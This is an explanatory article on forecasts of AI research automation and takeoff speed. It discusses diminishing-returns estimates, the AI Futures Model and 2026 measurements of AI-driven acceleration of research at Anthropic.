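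Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a simpler version of the objection. They imagine an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but can't help carry them out, which takes half of researchers' time. Progress can more than double without anyone working faster if each experiment the AI chooses is worth several ordinary ones, even though Amdahl's law seems to cap the speedup at two. Newman replied that this works when progress is the product of two factors, speed and quality of choice, but that real research involves many different activities, and excellence at one does not always make up for weakness at another. Lifland accepted that this objection was more sophisticated than the one the supplement addressed.

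Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded that the milestones already rule out the bottlenecks Newman had in mind. An SAR has to do the whole job of the best human researchers, so even its weakest relevant skill must be good enough, and it works 30 times as fast. Newman had described a case in which AI gives no help with activities that make up 1% of the work, which limits the speedup to 100-fold. Greenblatt noted that even if an SAR were no better than humans at those activities, it would still finish them in a thirtieth of the time, which raises the limit to 3,000-fold.

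Greenblatt thought the serious constraint was computing power for experiments, because a faster researcher still has to wait for results. The speedup then depends on how much more an AI can learn from the same chips. Greenblatt guessed that the best employees of an AI company use computing power about ten times as well as the median ones. An AI whose lead over the best employees was twice as large, in log terms, would use it 100 times as well as they do. That is a larger gain than Kokotajlo and Lifland assume for the SIAR, though Greenblatt still considered their multipliers too high.

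Newman conceded that the Amdahl's law argument depended mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. The argument still applies to the superhuman coder, which only has to master coding. But the supplement already allows for this by counting a 100-fold speedup in coding as a fivefold speedup in research.

The concession shifts the objection to the human-only years, because Newman considered the estimate for the first gap far too short for an SAR with such broad abilities. Newman argued that if the milestone is narrower than Greenblatt believes, the multipliers should be smaller. Greenblatt doubted that the broader definition adds much difficulty, because an AI able to do research at that level could quickly learn most other skills, and expertise outside machine learning and software rarely matters for making AI more capable.

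If Newman is right about the first gap, the forecast changes a lot, because a longer first gap also lengthens the later ones. With 8 human-only years instead of 4 and the same multipliers, the three gaps together would take a little over two calendar years instead of about ten months.

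## Diminishing returns and the model that replaced the gaps

The returns parameter r, the gain from each doubling of the research stock, cancels out of the formula for the later gaps. But other researchers have also estimated r, so it can be used to compare the human-only years with outside evidence. The value of r also determines whether AI research on fixed hardware would speed up or slow down.

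### Where the value of r came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland calculated r from their own guess that the step from an automated median researcher to a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would take five years. Adding five years to a stock of ten is 0.58 doublings. Based on their survey, they assumed the same step would make research about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings. Dividing 2.3 by 0.58 gives an r of about 4. If the step took ten years instead, the stock would double once and r would be 2.3.

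An r of 4 is therefore the five-year guess restated, so it isn't evidence for that guess. The rest of the forecast doesn't quite match an r of 4. At that value, the research between SAR and superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) would raise the progress multiplier 25-fold, but the takeoff model raises it only tenfold. The published gaps and multipliers imply an r of about 2.8 between SAR and SIAR, and about 1.6 between SIAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI). The forecasters later gave nearly the same values, 2.77 and 1.56.

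To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AIs do all the research and r is 2. Doubling the stock from 10 to 20 requires ten human-only years of work and makes research four times as fast. The next doubling, from 20 to 40, requires twenty human-only years of work, but takes half as much calendar time as the first because research is four times as fast. If r were 1, the work and the speed would both double, so each doubling would take as long as the last. If r were below 1, the work would grow faster than the speed, so each doubling would take longer than the last.

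Each doubling of the multiplier takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. When r is above 1, the doublings get shorter even without new chips, and this is called a software intelligence explosion. It ends when r falls below 1, which must eventually happen as software nears its physical limits.

### The dispute over r

Tom Davidson, whose 2023 model inspired the takeoff forecast's treatment of diminishing returns, put r at 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. He mainly measures efficiency, such as how much less training compute 2025 algorithms need to match a 2015 AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland object that this misses new capabilities. They would also ask how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 AI, and they suspect that the amount is enormous or that no amount would suffice. Davidson doubles r to allow for such gains, but Kokotajlo and Lifland consider this too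 little. They may be right, but they concede that these gains are harder to measure, and they offer no measurement.

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, thought even Davidson's numbers were too high. They argued that r is probably near or below 1 after accounting for how much research depends on data and on computing power for experiments. If r started above 1, they expected it to fall below 1 before efficiency improved tenfold. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that these constraints matter but expected r to stay well above 1.

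In their favor, their fivefold figure comes from a survey about the pace of a whole company's research on a fixed computing budget, so their r already includes some of the time that researchers lose waiting for experiments. However, the survey reflects only eight friends' judgments about present-day research. The two sides also disagree about how much further software efficiency can improve. Epoch's economic model caps it at 10,000 times today's level by default, while Davidson's caps it at a trillion times.

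*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects other published estimates. The central values run from 0.83, based on computer chess, to 1.89, based on language models, and the highest upper limit is 4. The value that Kokotajlo and Lifland derived from their guess is therefore at the top of the published range. The table below shows what different values would mean for the guess, starting from a stock of ten.

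| r | Origin | Human-only years for a fivefold gain | Length of each doubling of the multiplier, relative to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | The supplement's five-year guess | 5 | 0.59 |
| 2.3 | The supplement's ten-year alternative | 10 | 0.68 |
| 2 | Davidson, 2022 | 12 | 0.71 |
| 1.2 | Davidson, 2025 | 28 | 0.89 |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 60 | 1.15 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland noted that an r of 2 is within their range of uncertainty, and the table supports this, because 12 years is well inside their 80% interval of 1 to 25. Davidson's later value is just outside that interval. If r is 1.2, the human-only estimate for this step is too low by a factor of five to six.

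### Efficiency returns and capability returns

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, objects to measuring AI research labor on a single scale. On such a scale, enough first-year computer science students would equal one of the field's best researchers. Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks and tracks two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

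A software intelligence explosion requires the returns to both efficiency and capability to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans delay everything else. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining more automated labor.

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns by dividing the yearly growth in what AI can do with a given amount of computation by the growth in research staff. These rates are about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The capability estimate uses data from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, showing that the length of software tasks AIs can complete has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes a little under half of this trend to better software and calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the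 remaining human work. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulated draws. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the draws come from ranges chosen to span very noisy published evidence. The efficiency return is the lower of the two in 80% of draws, and estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of more than ten.

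Neither 3.45 nor 1.07 is the supplement's r. The 3.45 looks close to 4, but it describes how fast research could grow if AI labor were unlimited and only the tasks reserved for humans limited it. The 1.07 is more similar to r, but it rests largely on the falling cost of reaching a fixed level of performance, so Kokotajlo and Lifland's complaint about Davidson's method also applies to it.

The model also treats an AI that chooses experiments better than any human as just a more efficient one, and Tadepalli acknowledges that this leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research taste. Such taste drives the AI 2027 forecast after SAR. Research never becomes fully automated in Tadepalli's model, so the model is more informative about the approach to SAR than about the 19 and 95 years that follow. Its other large omission is computing power for experiments, which would probably make an explosion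 less likely if included.

### A simulation instead of human-only years

The AI Futures Model, which replaced the takeoff forecast in December 2025, simulates the research process. The milestones are points in that simulation, so the model doesn't require an estimate of how long humans would take between them.

At each moment, the simulated company has human and AI coders and computing power for experiments. These determine how many experiments it can run, and research taste determines how much it learns from each. What it learns adds to the research stock, which makes software more efficient, with diminishing returns. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives "effective compute", which determines the coding ability and research taste of the next AIs. The cycle then repeats with better AIs and more chips. The model still includes a human-only version of the trajectory, but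 only to help calibrate it against past trends.

The crucial new input is how quickly AIs gain research taste. The estimate is based on how fast AIs had moved through the range of human ability on other measures. In the old model, this speed was only implicit in the guess about how many years human-only research would take.

| | Takeoff supplement (April 2025) | AI Futures Model (December 2025, Lifland's parameters) |
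|---|---|---|
| Basis for diminishing returns | A guess about human-only years | How fast taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find |
| Computing power | Fixed | Growing |
| Length of each doubling of the multiplier, relative to the one before | About 0.7 | 1.2 at the median, if only taste improves |
| Chance of a takeoff at least as fast as the supplement's median | 50% | 38% |

In the third row, each doubling of effective compute brings only about a quarter of a doubling in taste at the median, while each doubling of software efficiency requires almost a third of a doubling of the research stock. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 0.8, the equivalent of r for taste alone. The authors' median estimate had moved below 1, as Erdil and Barnett had argued it should be.

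They remained very uncertain, however. In 38% of simulations the doublings still get shorter through taste alone, and in 17% they shorten at least as fast as in the old model. Takeoff still matches the old median in 38% of cases, because growing computing power and better coding also help. (The two 38% figures seem to be equal by coincidence.) Growing computing power also makes extremely slow takeoffs less likely, so the new forecast tends less than the old one toward either an explosion or a near standstill.

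The authors attribute the slower median mainly to the new method for estimating whether an explosion occurs, and within that mostly to how quickly AIs gain taste. The old forecast assumed a superhuman coder (SC) in March 2027, so a fair comparison should do the same. Among simulations where an SC arrives in 2027, 35% have doublings that shorten faster than in the old model, twice the share among all simulations. Some of the apparent slowdown therefore comes from including worlds where AI progress is slower in general.

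Kokotajlo trusted the new model less on takeoff than on the arrival of automated coding. He wrote that disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values, and that he expected little evidence to settle those disputes within a year.

### The authors' forecasts in 2026

The new model's takeoff usually starts from an "automated coder", an AI that a company would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers to do so. This milestone is weaker than SC because it doesn't require thirtyfold speed or numbers. Reaching ASI a given number of years after automated coder is therefore a somewhat faster takeoff than reaching it the same number of years after SC.

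In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that this longer stretch would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years. Both were higher than the model's 26% and 43%, mainly because the model omits AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland's median of about two years, from an AXRP interview, probably dates from about the same time. The interview was published on August 3, 2026, but recorded earlier, and a commenter on the model's announcement had already reported medians of two years for Lifland and a year and a half for Kokotajlo.

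Another method was to compare events with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Simply slowing the scenario to that pace would make takeoff last from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 75%.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described the August revision, which pushed the takeoff forecast in both directions. The model now included the time needed to train a new AI before the company can benefit from better software, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. But early results from P-Zero Research's test of research taste persuaded Lifland that taste was improving faster than he had assumed. Halstead reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts on the test's tasks,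 which have checkable answers. If that holds for real research, the first gap could be short, because taste is the main thing an SC is supposed to lack.

Three months later, Lifland and colleagues changed their minds much more. They expected an SAR in 2027, and on November 10 they wrote that there was a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Together these forecasts leave a substantial chance that the two will arrive less than a year apart.

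The main reason was a new estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic, which they interpret as a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Among the simulations that match the estimate, the median date for an SAR is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations range from mid-2027 to mid-2028. The matching simulations are rare runs of a model that had just failed a test, so the precise months deserve little weight. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the direction of the change but still put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

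### What a measured speedup can test

The new estimate came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included.

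The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of it. On a log scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of about 1.7, the figure Lifland and colleagues use. The assessment is also relevant to r. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of it had several plausible interpretations.

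A doubled pace of overall progress does not mean a progress multiplier of 2, partly because overall progress includes growth in training compute. If compute and software used to contribute equally and compute growth hasn't changed, software must now improve three times as fast to double the total. Counting only the part of the speedup credited to AI lowers the factor to 2.4. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 3.

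The other reason is that METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, whereas the progress multiplier compares it with what the current staff would now achieve without AI. Anthropic has more researchers and chips than it did in 2024, which would raise that unaided pace, but the easiest discoveries are gone, which would lower it. Cotra argues that these effects used to roughly cancel. After months of AI-accelerated research, new hiring can't make up for the loss of easy discoveries, so the true multiplier is probably somewhat above 2.4. That would still be well short of the 5 that Kokotajlo and Lifland assign to an SC.

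Researchers' labor must speed up much more than overall progress does, because testing ideas also takes computing power. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress requires labor to speed up by a factor of about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about 12. The agreement is encouraging, but Cotra's figure depends on assuming that labor and experiment compute matter equally.

Anthropic's own figures measure the share of its research work that AI leads, rather than the speed of the research. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic produced such figures by sorting the work into 378 categories, weighting them by staff time and rating how far AI had automated each. If the 26% took no time and nothing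 else changed, research would go only 1.35 times as fast, but the real effect could be larger if staff used the time they saved for more valuable work.

Measuring the multiplier directly would require comparable people to do the same research without AI, and few want to. In February 2026, METR estimated a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 from a study of this kind with software developers. METR considered those numbers too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part, a problem that gets worse as AI becomes more useful.

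Surveys avoid the problem by asking people to imagine the missing baseline. In Anthropic's surveys, the typical reported speedup in coding rose from 1.25x in September 2025 to 4x in April 2026, though the earlier survey covered only heavy users of its coding tool. People tend to overestimate how much AI speeds them up. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged a staff survey weak evidence about overall risk, citing the small sample, the way Anthropic framed the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. A constant bias would still leave the trend informative, but r and the progress multiplier both depend on the human-only pace, which Anthropic's researchers can now only estimate from memory.
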